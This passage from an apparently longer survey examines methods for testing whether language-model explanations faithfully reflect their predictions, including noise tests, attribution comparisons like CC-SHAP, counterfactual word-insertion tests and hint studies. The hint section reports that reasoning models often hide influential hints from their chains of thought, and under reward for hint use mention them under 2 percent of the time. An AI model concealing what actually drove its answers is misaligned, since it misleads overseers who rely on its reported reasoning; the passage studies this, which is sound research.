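The failures are also linked because the decoder produces the label first and conditions the explanation on it, so noise that corrupts the label can also affect the explanation. A model that ignored the question when explaining itself and wrote a stock sentence about whatever label it had just produced would pass the test, because its explanations would go wrong along with its labels. The quality score strengthens the link, since a wrong label with a matching explanation lowers both accuracy and explanation quality.

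Some of the steep fall in accuracy may come from the model losing its output format, which spoils both the label and the explanation. For example, when asked what to do when communicating with a boss, the model still began its output with the correct answer, "transfer of information", at a noise variance of 20, but it left out the separator. Wiegreffe and colleagues counted such outputs as wrong because they could not tell where the label ended. This is also why accuracy under heavy noise drops to 0, well below the 33 percent expected from guessing among three options.

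Joint stability can also mislead. In one example, the question is what a computer might cause for a person using it to talk to their granddaughter. The correct answer is "happiness", but the model answered "stress" and explained that "a computer is used to communicate with a granddaughter". Up to a noise variance of 15, the label stayed the same and the explanation changed only slightly. Both broke down at 20. This meets the test's criteria for robustness equivalence, even though the explanation doesn't support the label at any noise level.

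Parcalabescu and Frank were surprised that the explanations passed. They suspected that the thresholds for similarity between the two outputs were too loose, and that the result might depend on settings and design choices that Wiegreffe and colleagues had not justified well or varied to test their effect. The complaint seems fair. The comparison on CoS-E v1.0 is between the lowest point of one curve and the steepest part of another, and the method doesn't specify how far apart they would have to be for the model to fail. The published examples raise the variance in steps of five, and both outputs are bound to break down somewhere along the scale, so a match to within one step is not very demanding.

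### Later versions of the test

Few researchers have repeated the test, and those who did changed it in ways that affect what passing means. In *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations*, Majumder, Camburu and colleagues (2021) applied it to a model that explains before it predicts. The model selects words from the input, generates background facts about them, and writes an explanation from the facts and the input. It then predicts a label from the input and its internal representation of the explanation. They tested it on five tasks, two involving images. On e-SNLI, the explanations contributed least at a noise variance of 25, where accuracy also fell most sharply. They found similar trends on the other tasks.

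In this design, damage to the explanation can pass to the label, so it is again unsurprising that both fail under noisy inputs. Majumder and colleagues also added noise only to the background facts, and reported that the two outputs again became unstable together. This is better evidence because the predictor still had an undamaged copy of the input, so it could have kept its labels if it had not used the facts or the explanation. The result supports the claim that the label depends causally on the facts or the explanation, but it does not show that the explanation accurately describes the model's reasons.

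Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, used the noise to compare ways of scoring explanations. They trained the larger T5-Large on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with better human explanations than CoS-E. Their own score, REV, measures how much new information an explanation adds in support of the label that the model gave, right or wrong:

REV = log p(label | restatement, explanation) − log p(label | restatement)

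The restatement only combines the question and the answer in one sentence, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator". An explanation that adds nothing to the restatement scores 0.

For a model that predicts first, REV did not drop until the variance exceeded about 20. Below that level, the model sometimes gave wrong labels but generated reasonable-sounding explanations for them. The score of Wiegreffe and colleagues behaved differently on the same outputs because wrong labels increasingly dominated it as accuracy fell. The choice of score can therefore change the result, and it is one of the design choices that nobody had varied.

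An example from Chen and colleagues also shows that "stable" is ambiguous. Asked what is likely to happen after a day of housework, the model answered "get tired" at noise variances up to 10, "backache" at 15, "boredom" at 20 and "backache" again at 25, each time with a fluent explanation. If a stable explanation is one that keeps its quality, the label was unstable and the explanation largely stable, which counts against association. If it is one that keeps its content, both were unstable, which fits association. The explanation at 15 defines backache as "a condition of being tired" and argues that housework makes people tired, which supports the model's earlier answer, "get tired". Despite this mismatch, REV fell only from 1.36 to 1.29.

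Wang and Wu (2026) ran the most recent version of this test in *Improving Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Natural Language Explanations from LLMs*. Their model predicts how two passages relate, such as whether the second contrasts with the first or expands on it, and then explains its prediction. They replaced the quality score with consistency, the share of explanations that match the predicted label, so the measure no longer depends on correct answers. As they added noise, accuracy and consistency declined gradually together. At a noise variance of 0.2, accuracy had fallen from 73.14 to 53.25 percent, and the explanations had become irrelevant to the input.

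Wang and Wu take this shared sensitivity as further support for faithfulness. This goes well beyond the claim of Wiegreffe and colleagues, who offered the test only as a check on a necessary condition for faithfulness. The model also feeds the predicted label into the component that writes the explanation, and both tasks use the same encoder. A fall in consistency means that explanations match their labels less often, so it is hard to see why it would support a link between them.

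### A sharper test

An improved test would start by comparing the two outputs example by example. Average curves can coincide even if the labels fail on one half of the questions and the explanations on the other half. Let *p* be the share of labels that survive a given level of noise and *q* the share of explanations. If the two fail independently, they will still agree, by both surviving or both failing, on a share of examples equal to

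expected agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

When half of the predictions and half of the explanations survive the noise, unrelated outputs are expected to agree on 50 percent of examples, while tightly linked ones could agree on 100 percent. When only 5 percent of each survive, unrelated outputs are expected to agree on 90.5 percent, which leaves little room to detect a link. The comparison is therefore most useful at moderate noise, where some outputs survive and others don't.

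Assuming independence sets the baseline too low, though. Noise probably disrupts some questions more than others for any model, so even unrelated outputs would agree more often than the formula predicts. A better baseline is two separately trained models given the same noisy inputs, one that only predicts labels and one that only writes explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues had already trained both kinds of model for other experiments. If this pair's outputs agreed as often as the self-explaining model's, the test would provide no evidence of a link within that model.

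*Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) uses random explanations and random predictions as a control for measures of robustness, and counts any score other than 0 as an error. Separately trained models would be a stricter control for the noise test because their outputs, unlike random ones, respond to the input.

To control for the order of the outputs, the experimenter could also add noise to the input but give the decoder the original label before it writes the explanation. If the explanation recovers, its failure came through the label. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) uses a related control for attribution-based measures, a baseline model whose explanations draw only on the question and the answer, with no access to the features behind the prediction. Such a model should do badly on any good test of association, so if it passed the noise test, passing would be very weak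 evidence that a model's explanations are tied to its predictions.

The noise needs a common scale, because the effect of a given variance depends on the size of the vectors and on where the noise enters. Wang and Wu's model failed at a variance of 0.2 and Wiegreffe and colleagues' model at around 20, but these figures are not comparable. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), a study of methods for tracing a model's internal computations, scales the noise to the spread of the embeddings. It also repeats every experiment with replaced words instead of noise, so that the altered input is still an ordinary sentence.

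Replacing words may be the more important change, because noisy embeddings are out-of-distribution inputs. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) compared Gaussian noise with word replacement on the task of identifying which of two statements is illogical. The noise left a small chat model giving both answers similar probabilities, as if it no longer understood the task. Swapping the words that made a statement illogical moved the probability from one answer to the other. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggested extending their test to edits of individual words. These edits can't be scaled smoothly from light to heavy as noise can, but the model still produces a readable label and explanation after each one, and the experimenter knows exactly what changed.

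## Do the prediction and the explanation depend on the same input words?

Random noise disturbs every input word at once, so a prediction and an explanation can fail together even if they depend on different words. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore then tested individual words, using the same models and datasets. They reasoned that if the two outputs are associated, the words that matter for one should also matter for the other, a property they called feature importance agreement.

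### Finding the words that matter

T5 generates its output in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a raw score called a logit before turning the scores into probabilities. The gradient of a logit with respect to an input word's vector shows how much the logit would change if the vector changed very slightly. Wiegreffe and colleagues added up the absolute values of the gradient's components to get one number per input word, then summed over the output tokens:

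a(*x*ᵢ) = Σₖ ‖∇*l*ₖ‖₁

Here *x*ᵢ is the vector of the *i*-th input word, *l*ₖ is the logit of the *k*-th output token, ∇ is the gradient with respect to *x*ᵢ, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Because the model outputs the label first and the explanation second, the sum splits into two parts:

a(*x*ᵢ) = Σ(*k* in label) ‖∇*l*ₖ‖₁ + Σ(*k* in explanation) ‖∇*l*ₖ‖₁

Each input word now has two importance scores, one for the label and one for the explanation. On the hamburger question, the label scores were high for the answer option "have fun". The explanation scores were more even, with peaks at words such as "trying". A difference like this isn't necessarily a fault, since the model needs enough material to write a full sentence of explanation.

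Gradients don't always identify the important words, so Wiegreffe and colleagues first checked them with remove-and-retrain, masking the top 10, 20 or 30 percent of words in every input. Masking the words with the highest label scores lowered label accuracy more than random masking did, and the corresponding check for explanations also succeeded. But this check can't determine which words matter. Multiplying each gradient by the input did about equally well, yet the two methods shared only 17 percent of the words in their top 10 percent and 31 percent of those in their top 30 percent, compared with the 10 and 30 percent expected by chance.

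### The crossed test

Wiegreffe and colleagues masked the words that mattered most for the explanation, retrained the model and measured label accuracy. Then they masked the words that mattered most for the label, retrained the model and measured explanation quality.

On CoS-E v1.0, masking the input words that the explanation depended on lowered label accuracy more than masking random words did, though less than masking the words that the label depended on. Masking the label's words also damaged the explanations more than masking random words did. The same pattern appeared on CoS-E v1.11 and e-SNLI. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that labels and explanations were associated on all three datasets.

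The model exceeded the stated criterion, which required only that "at least one" of the two results be "notably different from random" and gave no figure for how different. Suppose a label depends on one word, and the explanation depends on that word and ten others. Masking the shared word could damage the explanation, and the model would then pass even though most of the words the explanation depends on don't affect the label. Parcalabescu and Frank's complaint about loose thresholds also applies here.

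Explanation quality is also hard to interpret. As in the noise test, the score falls as explanations get worse, then rises again once they become meaningless. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore counted a lower score than random as greater damage before the turning point, and a higher score as greater damage after it. The rule makes sense, but it means opposite results can both pass, and the experimenter has to locate the turning point from only three levels of masking.

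Random masking is an easy baseline to beat because it often removes words like "a" and "with", which hardly matter for the prediction or the explanation. A method that simply masked more nouns and verbs would probably damage both more than random masking does. Masking random content words would be a fairer comparison.

Like any remove-and-retrain test, this one measures the damage in a new model, so it can't show that the original model used the masked words. Two separately trained models, one for labels and one for explanations, might well pass, since the words needed to answer a question are often the words needed to write about it. When the test masks words important to the label and measures the effect on the explanation, the masking can also damage the explanation by changing the label, as the noise can in the noise test.

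### Comparing whole profiles with CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank also compare the input words behind the answer and the explanation, but without retraining. Their measure, CC-SHAP, calculates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. It gives each example a score between −1 and 1 and works for explanations written before or after the answer.

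The contributions are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players. Here the players are the input words and the payout is the probability of an output token. A word's Shapley value is the average change in that probability when the word is added to a partly masked input, taken over every order in which the words could be revealed. For an input of *N* words,

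φⱼ = Σ(*S* without *j*) [|*S*|! (*N* − |*S*| − 1)! / *N*!] · [v(*S* with *j*) − v(*S*)]

where *S* is a set of visible words, |*S*| is its size and v(*S*) is the probability of the output when only those words are visible.

Take the three-word review "Superb but long", which a model labels positive. Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.50 with all three words masked and 0.74 with all three visible. Revealing "superb" raises it by 0.42 if no other word is visible, by 0.38 if only "but" is, by 0.46 if only "long" is, and by 0.42 if both are. The formula gives the first and last cases a weight of 1/3 and the middle two a weight of 1/6, so the Shapley value of "superb" is

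0.42/3 + 0.38/6 + 0.46/6 + 0.42/3 = 0.42

Suppose the same calculation gives −0.06 for "but" and −0.12 for "long". The three values add up to 0.24, the difference between 0.74 and 0.50.

The next step is to divide each value by the sum of their absolute values, here 0.60. This gives contribution ratios of 0.70, −0.10 and −0.20, which no longer depend on how large the probabilities were. The explanation has a set of ratios for each of its tokens, and CC-SHAP averages them. If the explanation is "superb film", the ratios might be (0.90, 0.00, 0.10) for "superb" and (0.70, 0.20, −0.10) for "film", with an average of (0.80, 0.10, 0.00). The score is the cosine similarity of the two profiles, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed:

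CC-SHAP = (0.70 · 0.80 − 0.10 · 0.10 − 0.20 · 0.00) / (0.735 · 0.806) = 0.93

Suppose the model had instead written "superb though long", with average ratios of (0.45, 0.10, 0.45). This explanation describes the prediction better, since "long" did count against the label, but it would score only 0.45. The word lowers the probability of "positive" but raises the probability of an explanation that mentions length, and cosine similarity counts the opposite signs as disagreement. CC-SHAP can therefore give a model a lower score for mentioning evidence against its prediction.

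Scores on real models were low. On e-SNLI, the average scores for 11 models ranged from −0.11 to 0.18 when the explanation followed the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank highlighted scores of 0.10 or more as high, though the scale goes up to 1. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored higher there than the base versions. These values are hard to interpret without knowing how two unrelated models would score on the same inputs.

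### What CC-SHAP gains and costs

CC-SHAP doesn't require hand-edited inputs, annotated data, a helper model, or a judgment about whether an explanation mentions a particular word. This also makes it informative about weak models such as GPT-2, which often gives the same answer whatever an experimenter inserts into the input. GPT-2 can therefore look perfectly consistent on tests that detect inconsistency only when the answer changes, but CC-SHAP can still show that GPT-2's answer and explanation use the input differently.

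CC-SHAP still alters the inputs, because it computes Shapley values by masking parts of them. The out-of-distribution objection to erasure tests applies to it too. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) adapts CC-SHAP to emails and replaces words with a padding token. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that replacing words with a mask token lowered the comprehensiveness of attributions, and gives the token's unfamiliarity as the cause.

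An exact calculation is also impractical for most inputs, because even twenty tokens have more than a million possible subsets. Parcalabescu and Frank's method samples 41 of them. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* compared one kind of Shapley estimate based on 512 subsets with a reference based on 1,024 and found a rank correlation of 0.86. Its models and texts differed from Parcalabescu and Frank's, but the result suggests that estimates from much smaller samples could be quite noisy.

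Even with so few samples, CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, and Parcalabescu and Frank used only 100 examples per task. When they repeated the measurement three times on one task with seven models, the scores hardly changed. They attribute this to the input contributions, which stayed almost the same even when the model wrote a different explanation. They consider this stability an advantage, and it does help in estimating a model's average score. But it is a serious weakness when judging a particular explanation, because a score that barely changes with the explanation's content cannot show whether the explanation is right.

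### Different attribution methods, different results

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), Admoni, Amir and colleagues made the comparison on a much larger scale. They collected more than 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions from two Llama models, with five explanations for each answer, or about 428,000 explanations in total. CC-SHAP takes four minutes per explanation, so scoring them one after another would take more than three years. They instead used two faster attribution methods, LIME and layer integrated gradients. The second method adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

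They also compared cosine similarity with Spearman correlation, which uses only each profile's ranking of the words. For the larger model on a commonsense dataset, with LIME, the worst of the five explanations averaged 0.077 and the best 0.087 on cosine similarity, compared with 0.05 and 0.32 on Spearman correlation. Admoni and colleagues prefer Spearman because it separates explanations more clearly. In one example, a model answered "windy" to a question about sails. The explanation with the highest correlation (0.25) was that wind fills sails, while the one with the lowest (0.08) was mostly about calm seas. This example is encouraging, but a wide spread isn't evidence of sensitivity by itself, because the best and worst of five random scores would also be far apart.

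The scores had almost no relation to whether the answer was correct, which is what we would want from a test of faithfulness.

A more troubling result came from ranking the same explanations with both attribution methods on 10,880 examples. LIME and integrated gradients chose the same best explanation about 20 percent of the time, and their agreement on the top three was about 60 percent. Two unrelated rankings of five explanations would agree about as much on average, though Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement. On these figures, the choice of attribution method decides which explanation looks best, so results from only one method reveal very little about the explanation.

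### Making models use the same words

Comparing profiles began as a way to train models that answer questions about images. Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, used gradients to calculate how much each object in an image contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then took the cosine similarity of the two sets of contributions. For a picture of a surfer, they kept a human-written explanation that focused on the surfer, as the answer did, and discarded one that focused on the waves. About 30 percent of the human explanations could not be traced to the objects that contributed to the answer. They also added a term to the training objective that penalized low similarity.

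With randomly chosen training explanations, the average similarity was 0.38. Filtering raised it to 0.45, and the penalty raised it to 0.56. Training targeted this score, so a rise was likely, but the score on a separate check with LIME also rose, from 0.60 to 0.71 in one setting. The explanations came to draw on more of the same objects as the answers. However, their wording still came from people who knew nothing about the model, and neither the filter nor the penalty checked whether a sentence described what the model had done with those objects.

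Admoni and colleagues used a related approach for text, training a model on pairs of its own explanations to prefer the one whose ranking of input words was closer to the answer's. On the commonsense dataset, the larger model's average Spearman correlation under LIME rose from 0.18 to 0.21. Training on only the better explanation from each pair lowered it to 0.11. The gains carried over to other datasets but largely disappeared under other attribution methods. Admoni and colleagues argue that the model had not just learned the quirks of one method, since cosine similarity also improved, by up to 92.8 percent. But that increase was only from about 0.011 to 0.021, and the cosine similarity and Spearman correlation were calculated from the same attributions. If the model had learned to explain the real basis of its answers, any reliable attribution method should have shown some improvement.

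Ambsdorf tried to make the two profiles more similar by changing the information available to the explanation. In the model he studied, one module answers a question about an image and passes its internal features to a second module, which writes the explanation. The second module also receives the question and answer as text. This text is redundant because the features already encode both, and it lets the module write a plausible explanation without using the features. Ambsdorf expected that removing the text would increase similarity. He measured this with cosine similarity, rescaled so that 0.5 means unrelated profiles and 1 means identical ones. He tested the models on e-SNLI-VE, a version of e-SNLI with images as premises, and on VQA-X, a set of questions about images.

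| What the explanation module receives | Similarity on the text of e-SNLI-VE | Similarity on the text of VQA-X |
|---|---|---|
| Features, question and answer | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Features and answer | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Features and question | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Features only | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Question and answer only | 0.45 | 0.60 |

On e-SNLI-VE the text scores rose as expected, but the image scores stayed near 0.5 throughout. On VQA-X the text scores fell. Ambsdorf's baseline without the features (bottom row) scored higher on VQA-X than all three models that had lost redundant text, which is the most damaging result for the measure. Ambsdorf suggests that VQA-X may be too small, with too many possible answers, for the modules to learn shared features. That could explain the other models' low scores, but not why a module with no information about the answering process scored close to the highest.

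Ambsdorf also ran a crossed test without retraining, removing the inputs that mattered most for the explanation and recording how far the original model's confidence in its answer fell. Across examples, the results had almost no correlation with attribution similarity (absolute value below 0.2). Two reasonable measures of shared dependence in the same model can therefore rank explanations differently.

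### The same words used differently

An explanation could be wrong even if it depends on the same input words as the prediction. In the hamburger question, suppose the model chose "have fun" merely because of the word "friends", and then explained that people enjoy eating with friends. Both outputs would depend heavily on "friends", and the two profiles might be nearly identical, but the explanation would be wrong about how the model used the word.

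Ambsdorf gives a mathematical example of this problem. One function takes two numbers and returns the second. Another takes the same numbers and returns −1 if the second is zero and 1 otherwise. Both depend only on the second number, so their attribution profiles match even though they calculate different things. Ambsdorf nevertheless conjectures that similarity across a large set of difficult examples would justify treating the explanations as faithful, because it's hard to imagine an unfaithful model that achieved it. A large dataset does make coincidence unlikely, but content words matter for almost any task, so they would make the profiles more similar in every example, regardless of the dataset's size.

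Low similarity can be informative when the explanation depends on something the prediction ignores. A model that labels e-SNLI pairs from the hypothesis alone, as Camburu and colleagues' network did, might explain its labels by comparing both sentences. Comparing the profiles could then reveal that the explanation depends on the premise while the label does not. The experimenter would still have to rule out that the model needed the extra words just to write a complete sentence.

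Comparing a model's internal components comes closer to showing how it uses its input. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-32B to choose between products on behalf of fictional characters. Each character had hidden preferences over five attributes, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. In a separate session, the model reported how heavily it weighted each attribute. Early in training, its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights implied by its choices. Later the correlation was 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its weights.

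Atkinson and colleagues added small sets of trainable weights, called adapters, to the early and late versions. They trained one adapter per version for each of 32 new characters, then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The cosine similarity between the two sets of estimates averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Both groups had to use the same five attributes to make good choices, so comparing input words might not have revealed this difference.

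They then tested whether the shared components had a causal role by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. This is stronger evidence of a common mechanism than similar attributions alone.

However, the two groups' scores overlapped, and Atkinson and colleagues say their method can distinguish groups of models but not individual ones. They also suggest that an accurate reporter with low similarity may have reached the right report through a separate process. Every accurate adapter was built on the late version of the model and every inaccurate one on the early version, so other differences between the versions may explain some of the gap. The reports were also lists of five numbers, which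 are much easier to compare with a model's choices than explanations in ordinary sentences are.

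## When an added word changes the prediction, does the explanation mention it?

In their counterfactual test, Atanasova and colleagues added a word to the input and, if the prediction changed, checked whether the new explanation contained that word. This meant they didn't have to estimate which input words the model used.

### Planting a word

In one e-SNLI example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicted neutral and explained, "Not all men are tall." When the hypothesis became "A tall person in a blue suit", the model switched to contradiction, which is reasonable because the suit is black. But its new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", is untrue and doesn't mention the suit's colour, the only thing that had changed.

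Let f(*x*) be the prediction for input *x*, *W* the inserted words, *x*′ the input after the insertion and *e*′ the model's explanation for *x*′. The explanation fails the test if

f(*x*′) ≠ f(*x*) and no word in *W* appears in *e*′

Atanasova and colleagues tested T5-Base models on e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE, a set of sentence pairs in which the model picks the one that violates common sense. To find words that change predictions, they trained another T5-Base model as an editor. It learned to fill gaps of one to three tokens in ordinary inputs, given the label the tested model had predicted. At test time, they gave the editor a different label so that it would suggest words that fit that label, and tried four suggestions at each of four positions. As a baseline, they inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. The table combines the two searches and gives the range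 over four model designs.

| Dataset | Inputs for which an insertion changed the prediction | Share of those with the insertion unmentioned | Unmentioned, as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |

Atanasova and colleagues emphasise the highest totals, which run from 37 percent on e-SNLI to 59 percent on CoS-E. They warn that these are not overall rates of unfaithfulness, because the test covers only explanations of changed predictions and its results depend on how good the editor is. They note that trying more insertions could raise the totals, since each attempt is another chance to find a failure. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, add that the test evaluates the explanation of the altered input, which may not reflect how faithful the model is on the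 original.

Two of the four designs used one network for both predictions and explanations, and the other two used separate networks. None was consistently more faithful than the others, so there was no sign that sharing a network tied explanations more closely to predictions.

### Penalising irrelevant mentions

Siegel and colleagues pointed out that a model could get a perfect score by repeating its whole input as the explanation. The explanation would always include the inserted word, but readers couldn't learn from it which words mattered. A useful explanation also has to leave out words that didn't affect the prediction.

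On ECQA, Llama 2 70B's explanations failed to mention the inserted word in 24.1 percent of cases where the prediction changed, compared with 29.3 percent on e-SNLI and 70.0 percent on ComVE. By this measure, the ECQA explanations were the most faithful. But they were often long and repeated much of the question, and they were only slightly more likely to mention words that mattered to the prediction than words that didn't.

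The correlational counterfactual test, or CCT, therefore uses every insertion, including those that leave the prediction unchanged. It also measures how far each insertion shifts the model's probabilities. In the original test, a shift from 1 to 49 percent in a label's probability counts as no effect if the top label stays the same. Siegel and colleagues use the total variation distance between the probabilities before (*P*) and after (*Q*) the insertion:

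TVD = ½ · Σ |*P*(label) − *Q*(label)|

For example, a premise says that four horses are pulling a carriage, and the hypothesis says that the horses are scrawny. Llama 2 70B gave entailment a probability of 0.001, neutral 0.750 and contradiction 0.236. After the experimenters inserted "joyous" before "horses" in the premise, the probabilities were 0.001, 0.049 and 0.944. The distance is ½ · (0.000 + 0.701 + 0.708), or about 0.70. The new explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny", which counts as a mention. The test's score is the correlation over all insertions:

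CCT = corr(TVD, mention)

Here "mention" is 1 if the inserted word appears in the explanation and 0 otherwise. The score ranges from −1 to 1. A model can't raise its score by repeating its input, because its mentions then don't depend on the size of the shift. When Llama 2 70B gave its prediction before its explanation, it scored 0.411 on e-SNLI, 0.172 on ComVE and 0.083 on ECQA. This moved ECQA from first place to last among the three datasets.

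### phi-CCT and F-AUROC

Many commercial models do not reveal the probabilities that CCT needs. In 2025, Siegel and colleagues proposed a simpler version, phi-CCT, which records only whether the top label changed:

phi-CCT = corr(change, mention)

They found that it accounts for 92 percent of the variation in CCT across their experiments, while the original test accounts for 9 percent.

Let *h* be the share of prediction-changing insertions that the explanation mentions, *f* the share of other insertions that it mentions, and *k* the number of insertions that change the prediction divided by the number that don't. The original test reports only *h*. The correlation uses all three:

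phi-CCT = √*k* · (*h* − *f*) / √[(*hk* + *f*) · ((1 − *h*)*k* + 1 − *f*)]

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 insertions change the prediction, and that the explanations mention 60 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest.

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction changes | 30 | 20 |
| Prediction stays the same | 95 | 855 |

The original test gives a score of 0.60. For phi-CCT, *k* is 50/950, or 0.0526, so

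phi-CCT = 0.229 · 0.50 / √(0.132 · 0.921) = 0.33

Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 insertions change the prediction and the mention rates stay the same. The original score is still 0.60, but phi-CCT rises to 0.52 because the experimenter chose more effective insertions, even though the model is no better at mentioning the words that matter. The difference is still useful to a reader, because a mentioned word is now more likely to have changed the prediction. This was true of 300 of the 350 mentioned words, compared with 30 of 125 in the first case.

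The share of insertions that change the prediction can also determine whether long or short explanations score better. Suppose the same model writes longer explanations, which mention 85 percent of the words that change the prediction and 30 percent of the others. The gap between the two rates grows from 50 to 55 points. When 50 insertions change the prediction, phi-CCT still falls from 0.33 to 0.26, because the longer explanations also mention more of the many words that don't change it. When 500 do, phi-CCT rises from 0.52 to 0.56. Siegel and colleagues saw the first pattern in Qwen 2.5 72B, which scored higher when they asked it to be concise. On ComVE, only 1.4 percent of insertions changed its prediction.

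They designed another score, F-AUROC, to remove this dependence. It treats the explanation as a classifier of which insertions changed the prediction. The experimenter asks the model for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plots *h* against *f* for each length. The graph also includes the points for never mentioning the word (0, 0) and always mentioning it (1, 1). F-AUROC is the area under the outer boundary of these points. It is 0.5 if mentions carry no information about whether the word changed the prediction, and 1 if explanations mention the word exactly when it did.

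With only the shorter explanations from the example, the area is (1 + 0.60 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.75, whether 50 or 500 insertions change the prediction. Adding the longer explanations raises the area to 0.82. The score therefore measures how well a model can separate relevant from irrelevant words across several prompts. The one explanation that a user sees may separate them less well. Like phi-CCT, the score ignores how far the probabilities shifted.

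### Scores rise with task accuracy

Siegel and colleagues applied these measures to 75 models from 13 families, ranging from 500 million to 72 billion parameters. They used e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE, with 20,000 insertions per dataset. Random insertions often produce odd sentences, so they had a language model rank the candidates by how natural they sounded and kept the top 5 percent. All the scores rose with task accuracy, F-AUROC most consistently, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family.

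Large models still failed in individual cases. In one example, an older man was sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and Qwen 2.5 72B had to predict whether this implied that the man was outdoors. It gave neutral a probability of 99.8 percent, and its explanation was that he could be sweeping inside a building. When the word "greyish" was added to describe the building, the model gave entailment 93.8 percent. Its explanation was now that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, although the man was sweeping the ground in both versions.

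Siegel and colleagues suggest that the rise with accuracy could occur even if better models are no better at reporting their own reasoning. If a commonsense question has one natural solution, a competent model will probably use it, and a model trained to write convincing explanations will probably describe it. The explanation is then correct because it and the prediction follow the same human pattern. The researchers caution that scores on natural tasks may overstate faithfulness where it matters most, when people would disapprove of the real reason. Testing for this overstatement requires a cause that the model would not be expected to mention.

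### Hints and biasing features

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added misleading hints to prompts, such as a suggested answer or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. These hints changed the models' answers, but the models rarely mentioned them in their chain-of-thought reasoning. This test works like the counterfactual test, except that the insertion is larger and the explanation comes before the answer.

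Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, extended the approach to reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought mentioned only 25 percent of the hints that had influenced its answers, and DeepSeek-R1's mentioned 39 percent. They also trained models in settings that rewarded using a hint, and the models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

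*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without hints, then again with hints such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong option, or a line of metadata that gave that option as the answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested option. This happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that consist of text (the sixth reorders the options). A language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

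DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent, almost twice what Chen, Benton and colleagues had found. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a more lenient definition of acknowledgement. Because the results differ so much for nominally the same model, neither figure is a general measure of its faithfulness. Unlike Siegel and colleagues, Young found no strong relationship between model size and faithfulness. The two studies used different models, tasks and scores, but this result fits the suspicion that the trend with size depends partly on how natural the tasks are.

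These acknowledgement rates have the weakness that CCT was meant to fix. They cover only hints that changed the model's answer, so a model that mentioned every hint would score 100 percent. To detect this, an experimenter would also need to report how often the model mentions hints that did not change its answer.

A model can also switch to the suggested option by chance. On a four-option question, a model that changes its answer has only three others to choose from, so if an unrelated change in the prompt causes the switch, the new answer will sometimes match the hint. The reasoning would then be accurate without mentioning the hint, but the test would count it as a failure. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions, where an accidental match is much less likely. It also includes only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and counts a case as influenced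 only if the model switches to the hinted wrong answer.

### Mentioning a word and giving it as a reason

An explanation can mention a word without giving it as a reason. In one of Siegel and colleagues' examples, the premise says that children are napping and the hypothesis says that they are playing childish games. Llama 2 70B explained that they can't do both. After the experimenters changed "playing" to "gloriously playing", the model gave the same reason but copied the new wording: "Children cannot be gloriously playing childish games". The test counts this as a mention, and it would even count an explanation that called the word irrelevant.

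The test can also fail an explanation that gives the right reason in other words. In the blue suit example, the explanation "the colours do not match" would fail because it does not contain "blue". Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 outputs by hand and found no such paraphrases, so this probably had little effect on their results. It could matter more for chat models, which phrase their explanations more freely. Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to judge whether an explanation credits the inserted word, but early results suggested that this might introduce other errors.

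The choice of judge greatly affects the results. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in several ways. One method counted any case containing a phrase such as "the professor suggested" as an acknowledgement, then had a panel of three language models judge the rest. Another had Claude Sonnet 4 judge every case by whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The table gives the percentage of cases that each method accepted.

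| Hint | Phrase search, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor favours the option | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| The model supposedly chose the option before | 68.6 | 35.5 |
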